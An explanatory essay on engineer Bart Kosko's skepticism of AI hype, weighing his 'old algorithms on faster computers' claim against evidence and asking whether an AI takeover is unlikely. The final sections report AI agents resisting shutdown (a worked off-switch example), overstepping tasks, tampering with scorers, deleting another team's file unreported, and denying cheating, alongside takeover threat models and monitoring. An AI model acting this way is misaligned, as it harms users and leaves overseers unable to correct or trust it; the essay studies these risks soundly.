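# Bart Kosko's skepticism of AI hype and what it implies for AI risk

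## Who Bart Kosko is and what he has said about AI

Bart Kosko (born 1960) is an American engineer, lawyer and writer who teaches electrical engineering and law at the University of Southern California (USC). He researches fuzzy logic, neural networks and noise. He has long criticized the way people talk about artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks AI has advanced mostly because computers got faster, while the algorithms stayed old. He also thinks AI systems are unlikely to gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes, an outcome known as an AI takeover.

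Kosko came to USC from Kansas on a scholarship for music composition and left with degrees in philosophy and economics. According to IEEE.tv's *Bart Kosko*, he then earned a master's degree in applied mathematics, a doctorate in electrical engineering and a law degree, and he is licensed to practice law in California. USC hired him in 1987. USC Viterbi's *Kosko receives Hebb Award from International Neural Network Society* (2023) reports that the society gave him the award in June 2023 for his career-long work on neural learning. He therefore criticizes AI as an insider, having worked on neural networks for decades before the public had heard of them.

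### His technical work

A neural network is made of simple, connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighting some more than others, and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does.

Kosko's best-known network, the bidirectional associative memory of 1988, has two layers of on-off units with links running both ways. It stores pairs of patterns, A and B, each written as a row of +1s and −1s. To store a pair, one multiplies every entry of A by every entry of B, which gives a table of numbers, and then adds up the tables for all the pairs:

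M = A₁ᵀB₁ + A₂ᵀB₂ + …

The entries of M are the link weights. A user with only a damaged copy of A₁ feeds it to the first layer. Signals then pass back and forth between the two layers through M, without a teacher or central controller, until no unit changes. Kosko proved that this process always ends, because every unit that flips lowers the quantity E = −AMBᵀ, and E cannot keep falling when the units have only finitely many on-off arrangements. With luck, the network settles on the original stored pair.

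Multiplying the entries pair by pair is a version of the neuroscientist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons which fire together wire together. The society named its award after Hebb. Kosko's variant, differential Hebbian learning, strengthens a link when two units *change* together, which makes it better suited to guessing at causes.

His work on noise starts from the fact that a little noise can help a detector pick up a weak signal. A detector with a threshold misses any signal too weak to reach it, but adding random noise sometimes pushes the sum over the threshold. This happens most often when the signal is strongest, so the detector begins to pick up the signal's shape. Too much noise drowns the signal again. One of his examples, in Art Bell Archive's *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), is an antenna made from a single carbon nanotube, in which noise improved detection. More recently, he has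 used carefully chosen noise to speed up the training of large neural networks.

Kosko became known to general readers for fuzzy logic, a form of reasoning in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. His book *Fuzzy Thinking* illustrates it with a rule for an air conditioner: if the air is cool, set the motor speed to slow. Suppose air at 17°C is cool to degree 0.8 and warm to degree 0.2, and a second rule sets the motor to medium when the air is warm. If slow means 20% of full speed and medium means 60%, the controller weights each speed by how far its rule applies and runs the motor at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28% of full speed. As the room warms, the motor speeds up gradually instead of jumping at a boundary between cool and warm. Kosko extended the same thinking to fuzzy cognitive maps, which are diagrams of causes and effects with weighted links and feedback loops. A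 user can run a map forward to see where it settles.

### Training, and what a language model is

The memory described above stores its patterns in one pass, but most modern networks need training. Kosko (2015) explained training in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* with the example of a network that recognises your face. Someone feeds the network images with and without your face, and it outputs a number for each. The target is 1 if your face is in the image and 0 if it is not. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error, the parameters shift slightly, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. The trained network can then take any image and output the probability that it contains your face.

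Kosko calls this function approximation, which means learning a rule that maps inputs to outputs closely enough to match examples. A pocket calculator's square-root button maps 9 to 3. The face network does the same sort of job on a much harder function, and Kosko sees no reason to call what either does thinking.

A large language model, the kind of system behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Kosko's 2015 description fits this process fairly well if words replace pixels, though it may leave out something important.

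### The record, and how far to trust it

Kosko has talked about AI in public for more than thirty years, but he wrote little of the record himself. The two most reliable sources are the 2015 essay he wrote for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors about machines that think, and his July 2023 foreword to the digital reissue of *Fuzzy Thinking*. For the first edition of that book and its successor, *The Fuzzy Future*, the sources are Kirkus reviews from 1993 and 1999. The reviewers' paraphrases are decent evidence of what the books cover but weak evidence of how carefully Kosko worded his claims.

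Most of the rest comes from Coast to Coast AM, a late-night American radio show. A station website that carried the show's *AI Advancements & Controversies / Quantum Consciousness* (2026) describes it as dealing with UFOs, strange occurrences and life after death. Nobody in that studio was likely to press Kosko on the mathematics, though this does not make his remarks wrong. The show publishes a summary of a few paragraphs after each broadcast. The summaries on Kosko begin with *Artificial Intelligence* (2009) and continue with *A.I. Advances/ The Power of Intention* (2017), *AI & Science of the Future / Incredible Near-Death Experience* (2020), *AI & Neural Learning* (2023), *AI & Digital Advancements / Bigfoot Insights* (August 2025) and *AI* (January 2026).

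These summaries contain short quotations, which are probably accurate, and a good deal of paraphrase by staff who are not engineers. They also contain errors. For example, the 2020 summary calls his novel about cooling the planet *Cool Time*, but *Books*, the list on Kosko's own website, gives the title as *Cool Earth*. The Art Bell Archive, a site devoted to the host of the 2009 interview, describes that conversation in more detail, but its account is unsigned. The record of another radio interview, in November 2024, is an automatic transcript. Transcription software mishears words, so the transcript is more reliable for the gist of his remarks than for his exact wording.

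| Date | Source | Kosko's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Book, through Kirkus Reviews | Fuzzy logic fits reality better than true-or-false logic and makes "smart" machines |
| 1999 | Book, through Kirkus Reviews | Surgeons could replace the brain with chips, piece by piece |
| August 2009 | Summary by Coast to Coast AM | Computers have long since met the older goals of AI |
| 2015 | Essay by Kosko | Machines approximate functions; the real advance is in computer speed |
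| September 2017 | Summary by Coast to Coast AM | Machine learning is in a "gold rush" of innovation and investment |
| June 2020 | Summary by Coast to Coast AM | Chip implants will come for medicine first, then for memory |
| July 2023 | Summary by Coast to Coast AM | Language models cannot tell whether their answers are right |
| August 2025 | Summary by Coast to Coast AM | ChatGPT grew out of algorithms from the 1980s |
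| January 2026 | Summary by Coast to Coast AM | Conversational AI recognises patterns and does not understand |
| September 2026 | One-line announcement by Coast to Coast AM | Topic only: the risks of AI to humanity |

### What he means by hype

The hype that Kosko objects to is mostly a mistake about what is inside the machine. He argues that people hear "artificial intelligence" and think of film plots. Then, when the machine produces fluent answers, they imagine a person inside it.

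The second half of this predates chatbots. According to the Art Bell Archive, Kosko used the 2009 interview to reject the idea that AI arrives when a machine "wakes up". He called this a homunculus fallacy, after the little man imagined inside the head, watching what the eyes take in. The little man explains nothing, because we would then have to ask who sits inside him.

The 2015 essay illustrates the power of words with k-means clustering, a method that sorts data into k groups by alternately assigning points to the nearest centre and recomputing the centres. The method dates from the 1960s at the latest, and Kosko pointed out that the same procedure has since gone under "AI-suggestive names" such as self-organizing maps. He also quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who foresaw in 1961 that plain step-by-step improvement might look from outside like flashes of insight.

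Companies get some of the blame too. Kosko has praised a book by the engineer Robert Marks as cold water on "Big-Tech hype".

Kosko does not claim that AI is useless, and accepting that it is useful is compatible with denying that machines are conscious. In 2009 he told Art Bell that calculus, voice recognition and image recognition had all once counted as AI and that computers could now do them. In January 2026, according to Coast to Coast AM, he said that language models predict text with "stupid accuracy", and he discussed AI agents that work together on tasks without supervision, tutors that adapt to each student, and individual help with legal and accounting work.

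This is a plausible account of the audience, since people do see minds in things that talk. It explains why someone might overrate a chatbot, but not how capable the chatbot is. A listener whose ideas about AI come from films could still be right about the danger by accident. To cast doubt on the technology's capabilities, Kosko needs the technical claim about old algorithms and fast computers to hold up.

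### Minds on chips

Kosko's 2015 essay gives little sign of what he expects in the long run. In the 1993 edition of *Fuzzy Thinking*, according to Kirkus Reviews, he chose to be frozen at death. By 1999 he had a more elaborate plan, in which successive operations would gradually replace the brain's "meat" with chips and make the patient immortal and quicker-witted. The Kirkus reviewer thought this might start a Kosko cult.

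In 2009, Kosko told Art Bell why he favored replacing the brain bit by bit. If someone copies your whole brain onto a chip at once, you may reasonably wonder whether the person who wakes up is you or a stranger with your memories. If a surgeon replaces one small piece at a time and you stay conscious throughout, there is no moment when you could have been swapped for someone else. Philosophers have long argued over this question, and gradual replacement does not settle it for everyone.

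In 2017 Coast to Coast AM quoted Kosko as expecting brain uploads "within the next century". In 2020 he worried that people whose subscription to a memory back-up lapsed could be left with a "big hole" in their consciousness, much like stroke patients. In August 2025 he praised Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and predicted that implants, which now help disabled people, would one day let users download knowledge directly.

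He does not think any of this is close. In 2009, according to the Art Bell Archive, he described an IBM project in Switzerland that needed massive computing power to imitate one small column of a rat's cortex, and estimated that imitating a whole human cortex would take many football fields of such machines.

Kosko's long-run expectation that human minds will run on chips is more compatible with his claim that "machines don't think" than it first appears. A chip that takes over the work of an existing brain continues a mind that was already there, whereas a trained network starts from random numbers and examples. But someone who expects a human mind to run on chips cannot also hold that chips are the wrong material for a mind, so Kosko's doubts about AI have to rest on what current algorithms lack. In 2009 he named one possible missing piece, a hormonal system, which drives will and greed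 in people.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Much of what Kosko says about AI has not changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He still says that machines match patterns, that their methods are decades old, that faster computers made the difference, and that no machine is about to become conscious. The August 2025 Coast to Coast AM summary is nearly a paraphrase of the essay he wrote ten years earlier, but it adds his reply to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who warns that AI could wipe out humanity.

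Kosko did have to explain why the old methods suddenly worked so well on language. In 2025 he said that natural language has a great deal of built-in structure, which gives the network a lot to learn from. His 2015 explanation relied almost entirely on computer speed, so he now gives some of the credit to the data.

In his 2015 essay, Kosko referred to "hundreds or thousands" of network parameters, which was low even then, since large image networks already had tens of millions. In January 2026 he was talking about Google's Gemini and more than a trillion parameters. He also relied in the essay on Moore's law, the doubling of circuit density every two years or so, but by 2025 he thought silicon electronics was approaching its physical limits and expected chips that compute with light to take over. Because he credits AI's progress to faster computers, his account implies that progress will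 slow if those chips arrive late.

The largest shift is in what worries him. Since July 2023 he has repeatedly raised the problems of error and black boxes, systems whose outputs we can see but whose reasons we can't. Coast to Coast AM reported that he had tested many language models himself and called the rush to adopt them "digital delirium". The role of fuzzy logic also changed, from running smart devices, trains and planes in Kirkus's 1993 review to making an AI system explain itself in Kosko's 2023 foreword. He says there that the original book already described this technique, under the name "Data in, Rules out", so he may have changed his emphasis more than his mind. The shift may also partly reflect what radio hosts asked him, since they ask about whatever is in the news, and after 2022 that was chatbots.

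Kosko's most recent known appearance was on Coast to Coast AM on 14 September 2026, to discuss the risks of AI to humanity. Fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the preceding days, as Brumfiel (2026) reported for the US public broadcaster NPR in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. The announcement of Kosko's appearance gives his topic but not what he said, so it would take the recording or a full transcript to learn whether the events of 2026 have changed his views. Until one is found, January 2026 is the latest date for which his views are on record.

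## Is AI old algorithms on faster computers?

### The argument from statistics

Kosko's slogan rests on a mathematical claim. In 2015 he identified k-means clustering, which sorts unlabelled data, and backpropagation, which learns from labelled examples, as two algorithms that account for much of applied AI. He wrote that both are special cases of expectation-maximization (EM), a two-step statistical method that repeatedly adjusts a model to make the observed data more probable under it. He concluded that any supposed intelligence in the machine is "just ordinary statistics after all".

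K-means is simple enough to run by hand. For example, to split four points on a line, at 1, 2, 9 and 12, into two groups, we can start with centres at 1 and 2. The algorithm assigns each point to its nearest centre, so 1 forms one group and 2, 9 and 12 form the other. The squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its centre, is 0 + 0 + 49 + 100 = 149. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average of its group and reassigns the points.

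| Stage | Centres | Groups | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 2 | {1} and {2, 9, 12} | 149 |
| After the first move | 1 and 7.67 | {1} and {2, 9, 12} | 52.67 |
| After the second move | 1.5 and 10.5 | {1, 2} and {9, 12} | 5 |

Between the two moves, the point at 2 changes groups because it is nearer to the centre at 1 than to the one at 7.67. After the second move, every point is already grouped with its nearest centre, so the procedure stops.

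Nobody told the program which point belonged to which group. EM treats missing facts of this kind as a hidden variable, Z. Let y be the data, θ the model's parameters, θₜ the current guess at them, and f(y, Z | θ) the probability that the model gives to the data and the hidden facts together. Each round then has two steps:

- E-step: work out Q(θ | θₜ), the average of ln f(y, Z | θ) over the possible values of Z, weighting each value by its probability given y and θₜ.
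- M-step: take as θₜ₊₁ the θ that makes Q(θ | θₜ) largest.

K-means does this in a cruder form. It fills in the hidden facts by assigning each point to a single cluster, with no allowance for doubt, and improves the model by moving the cluster centres.

EM never makes the fit worse. Osoba (2013), in *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms*, a doctoral dissertation that Kosko supervised, set out the standard proof. Write L(θ) for the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the data under θ. It splits into two parts, L(θ) = Q(θ | θₜ) − H(θ | θₜ), where H averages ln f(Z | y, θ) using the same weights as Q. H is largest at θ = θₜ, so moving away from θₜ can't increase the amount being subtracted. Therefore

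L(θ) − L(θₜ) ≥ Q(θ | θₜ) − Q(θₜ | θₜ).

Whatever raises Q raises the log-likelihood by at least as much.

The inequality requires only a better Q, not the best possible one, so generalized EM accepts any improvement. This version of EM covers backpropagation, with the activity of the network's inner neurons as the hidden variable. Because H peaks at θₜ, its slope there is zero, so L and Q have the same slope at that point. Backpropagation calculates the slope of L, and training moves the parameters a small step uphill, which is therefore also a step up Q. Osoba proved that the two update equations are the same. The argument requires an error measure that corresponds to a log-likelihood, as the usual one for language models does, and steps small enough not to overshoot. In practice, programs estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, so a single step sometimes goes downhill.

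EM also stops at a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit tall, and k-means starts with its centres at the midpoints of the two long sides, the centres never move and the squared error stays at 16. Centres at the midpoints of the short sides would cut it to 1. *Noisy Expectation-Maximization* (Osoba and Kosko, 2018) notes that users can get round this by running EM from several starting points. The paper's own contribution was to speed up EM with carefully chosen noise, which in one test cut the average number of rounds from 10 to 7.

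The mathematics describes training accurately, but it is a poor guide to what the trained system can do, because it applies equally to a network that finds faces and to one that proves theorems. How capable the system can become depends on the network's design, size and data. Training by small improvements doesn't rule out advanced abilities, since natural selection also works that way and it produced human mathematicians. Calling the result function approximation doesn't rule them out either, because a mathematician who reads a problem and writes out a proof also turns an input into an output.

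### Faster computers, or more of them?

The other half of the slogan is about hardware, for which there are measurements. Kosko credited AI's progress to Moore's law. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain over ten years.

The computation that developers put into training has grown much faster. A four-fold increase every year compounds to about a million-fold in ten years, and recent growth has been faster. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) that training computation for frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or five-fold a year (90% range: four-fold to six-fold).

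Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together these give 1.49 × 3.5 ≈ 5.2, close to the whole growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, cheaper performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth, and the rest comes from companies spending more to buy far more chips and run them for longer.

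So "many more computers" would be more accurate than "faster computers". This barely weakens Kosko's argument, which depends on how much arithmetic the machines do, not on how they come to do it. It does change what might slow AI down. Kosko has pointed to the physical limits of silicon, but investors could stop funding more computers before chips reach those limits.

### How much the algorithms added

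Researchers usually compare algorithms with hardware by measuring how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. Evidence that the algorithms mattered already existed when Kosko wrote his essay. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace covering chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that in most of these fields, gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She thought these figures were probably optimistic, since people tend to measure the fields that are doing well.

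*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effects of more computation and better methods. It found that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given score about every 8 months (95% interval, 5 to 14 months), which is much faster than Moore's law. Growth in computation still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did. Kosko was therefore right that computation was the larger factor, but wrong to treat the algorithmic progress as mere tweaks.

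Ho and colleagues inferred the total from past results but did not establish which inventions produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those inventions by training small networks, changing one component at a time and measuring how much computation each change saved. Together, all the changes they tested, including replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

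They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the gap between the two widened as the networks grew. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of computation used in 2023 gives a total reduction of 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounts for another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

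This result partly supports Kosko's view. At small scales, according to Gundlach and colleagues, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by only about 20-fold, a smaller gain than Moore's law delivered. Most of the gain from better algorithms appears only in very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training computation to use them.

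But the same numbers also weaken Kosko's case. If matching a 2023 model with 2012 methods takes 3,360 times as much computation, Moore's law would need more than twenty years to make up the difference. The estimate is shaky because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from LSTM experiments to computing budgets about 100,000 times larger. They also left out data selection and everything after 2023.

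Training data matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained networks on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by 3.7. These were small models answering fairly easy questions, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large ones. They also think better recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. If so, some of the progress that seems to come from computers came from people working out how to use them.

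The overall rate remains uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, gives a best guess that better methods and data together now reduce the training computation needed about ten-fold a year, with an 80% range from two-fold to fifty-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli also used an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and extra computation for the rest. A roughly even split seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it is far from Kosko's claim that the real advance has been in computer power.

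### Do transformers and reinforcement learning count as new?

Kosko could answer that none of this is new in the sense he meant. The transformer dates from 2017, two years after his essay, but developers train it with backpropagation, just as they trained the LSTM. The network is arranged differently. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a running memory, while a transformer takes in all the words so far and calculates how much weight each should have in interpreting the others. This removes the bottleneck of the running memory and lets thousands of chips work on a long passage at once.

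Whether that counts as a new algorithm depends on the definition of "algorithm". If an algorithm is the rule for adjusting parameters, the field still uses a method from the 1980s or earlier. But an engineer who reorganised a calculation to cut the computation it required 352-fold would normally get credit for a new algorithm. Kosko's narrower usage makes his claim easier to defend but less informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that algorithmic advances can make qualitatively new capabilities possible, as well as reducing the computation needed for existing ones.

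Reinforcement learning is a harder case for Kosko. A system tries things, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. The idea is old, and Minsky discussed it in the 1961 paper that Kosko admires. It is still hill climbing, but it climbs expected reward instead of the probability of some data, so the EM proof doesn't carry over directly. More importantly, no teacher supplies the right output. In Kosko's face example, someone has to label every image with a 1 or a 0. A system learning to prove theorems needs only a way to check whether its attempt worked, and it can arrive at proofs that nobody has written down.

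Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The first came out in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) considers this a real but partial algorithmic breakthrough. Reinforcement learning can't start until a system sometimes succeeds by itself, and years of better data had made language models good enough to do so. The old idea worked here only once the models were good enough, which is close to what Kosko would have predicted.

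### What the machines can now do

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

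Epoch revised the problem set, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, but no revision plausibly explains a rise of that size. OpenAI's role is a better reason for suspicion, because it paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, which is the opposite of what you'd expect if the model had memorised answers.

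AI systems have also settled questions whose answers nobody knew, which a system that only retrieved stored answers could not do. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI system disproved this in May 2026. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra had solved ten long-open problems, with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

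AI's abilities are still uneven. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four systems solved none.

Extra computation still helps, as Kosko would expect. In October 2026 the First Proof (2026) project gave AI systems ten research problems and had experts grade the answers. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a program built on Astra that uses far more computation, solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil also organises the work differently, so the two extra solutions can't be attributed to computation alone.

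It is an open question whether AI could keep improving without more computers. Tadepalli modelled what would happen if AI systems did a growing share of AI research while the supply of chips and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. The result depended most on how quickly AI systems come to need less computation for the same work, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computation for training new systems would hold progress back, which is the limit one would expect if Kosko is right.

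Kosko's 2015 essay makes no numerical forecast to check against these results, but much of its closing prediction, that tomorrow's thinking machines would be "old algorithms running on faster computers", has proved right. Backpropagation is still the core of training, computation has probably been the largest single source of progress, and hill climbing has come to look more impressive as the machines have grown. He was wrong about Moore's law, which supplied only a small part of the extra computation, and he left out the gains from better data and network design. He also offered no way to estimate how capable the old methods would become with enough computation, so a reader who accepted his whole account of training in 2015 could still have been astonished by the mathematics AI was doing in 2026.

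## Does it follow that an AI takeover is unlikely?

### From arithmetic to safety

Kosko's 2015 essay gets from the mathematics of training to the risk of a takeover in two sentences. Kosko pointed out that AI algorithms do little except add and multiply on a huge scale. He concluded that they are "not likely to suddenly wake up one day and take over". The argument needs a step that he left unstated, which is the third line here:

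1. AI algorithms consist mainly of additions and multiplications.
2. Additions and multiplications are unlikely to wake up.
3. A machine would have to wake up before it could take over.
4. So an AI takeover is unlikely.

Kosko has stuck to his conclusion that an AI takeover is unlikely. In a November 2024 radio interview, he called the risk "pretty slim", according to the automatic transcript. In August 2025, according to a summary by Coast to Coast AM, he replied to Geoffrey Hinton that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity and that the real dangers were cyberwarfare and misuse. The summary gives no new reason for thinking human extinction unlikely, so his 2015 argument is still the fullest on record.

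The algorithms are indeed mostly arithmetic. It is harder to say whether arithmetic can produce consciousness, especially for someone who expects human minds to run on chips. But even if Kosko is right that no machine will ever become conscious, his conclusion assumes, without saying so, that a takeover requires consciousness, and the people who warn of a takeover don't accept that assumption.

### An argument without an awakening

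The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for concern about an AI takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that intelligence, in the sense of skill at reaching goals, can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not care about people. He added that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruptions, so systems with quite different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

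Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a shorter version that November on Edge, the website that published Kosko's essay the following year. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes the central passage. The main concern, Russell wrote, is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He measured the quality of a decision by its expected utility:

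EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

For each action a, the system multiplies the value U(o) of every possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given a, and adds up the products. Then it picks the action with the largest total. Kosko writes that machine learning involves no more thinking than "calculating some sums and then picking the biggest sum". He meant this to be deflating, but it also fairly describes the kind of machine that Russell worries about.

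A small example shows why such a machine might resist correction. Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for not finishing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch, even though it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. If the designers subtract 0.2 for touching the switch, disabling it scores only 0.8 and the system leaves it alone. So designers can avoid the danger in principle, but only if they think of this penalty and every other one they will need.

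Russell's reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), also explains why leaving something out of a system's objective can do so much harm. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, Russell argues, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant by controlling the speed of the machines and the share of waste that goes through a filter. If its score counts only speed, and the filter draws power that the machines could use, the highest-scoring plan is to filter none of the waste. Russell compared this kind of outcome to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

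Hinton and Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, made their warnings more urgent in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia's report on that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton said superintelligence is closer than people expected and nobody knows how to keep it under control. Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His worry is about what training produces, so it could be true even of a machine with no inner life.

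Kosko is closer to Bostrom and Russell than his conclusion suggests. He defines intelligence as behaviour that changes a performance measure, so a machine can be intelligent without being conscious. Russell, in *Defining Intelligence*, likewise looks for the program that performs best on a given machine in a given kind of environment, allowing for the machine's limited speed. Under either definition, a system that outmanoeuvres its owners in pursuit of a badly chosen score counts as intelligent. Kosko also expects scaling to continue for a decade or more, so he accepts that machines will probably become much more capable. He would have to disagree with Bostrom and Russell about what the machines will pursue, or about whether people can stop them.

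### The best case for Kosko

Kosko may have used "wake up" figuratively, to mean that arithmetic won't suddenly develop ambitions of its own. That would make his argument much more interesting. A takeover requires a system to pursue an aim over a long period, gain enough power, and defeat the people who try to correct it. Great capability doesn't guarantee any of these.

The hill climbing in Kosko's essay is done by the training program, which leaves behind a fixed function when training ends. A search for high scores can produce a function that doesn't itself search for anything. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, which followed Russell's reply, gave the example of a chess program that chooses each move from the current position alone. It will only ever make chess moves, however good it becomes.

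Others in the discussion were not reassured. One pointed out that a system can behave as if it were maximising something even if nobody programmed it to, and that people often threaten one another without having consistent preferences. The chess program is also safe mainly because its job is narrow. Developers now put language models in a loop, give them tools and a task, and let them act until the task is done. The model is still a fixed function, but the whole system pursues a goal while it runs.

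Power is a separate obstacle to an AI takeover. In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that prompted Russell's reply, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) asked readers to imagine cheap, 3-D-printed assassination drones, sent out either by terrorists or disaffected teenagers or by an AI system. Lanier argued that it makes no difference who sends them, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. Society would have to control the drones in either case.

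This is good advice about drones, but it is a weaker argument against worrying about AI, because it matters who is behind the attack. Police can arrest teenagers, and a terrorist group can run out of recruits. A capable AI system that finds one route closed could look for another, or could pay or persuade people to act for it. Lanier also relied on the fact that no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run such an attack, which does not rule out that a later one could be.

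Kosko's best evidence is probably that people can still catch and correct current AI systems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue from about June 2026, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents were nearly as severe as what an agent would have to do to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which it runs outside its developers' control. But the agents appeared to be far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

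That is reassuring about the agents of mid-2026, but Kosko expects more capable ones. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "alignment survival story" for a future in which AI becomes extremely powerful and humanity survives because people have given it human values. They doubt this will work, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours. Kosko's arithmetic doesn't show that people will stay in control, so someone who expects another decade of scaling and still thinks the risk is slim needs either this story or some other reason to believe they will.

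### What AI agents do in tests

Experiments can partly answer whether trained systems pursue things that nobody wanted. One test in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan tested 20 models and averaged the share of cheating runs over the scenarios.

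| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one case, the agent had to free up space in file storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This is a small-scale example of Russell's forgotten variable, because the task description included free space but left out the other team.

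The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models means little. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it has some commercial interest in the subject because it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found the same behaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most did not admit it when asked.

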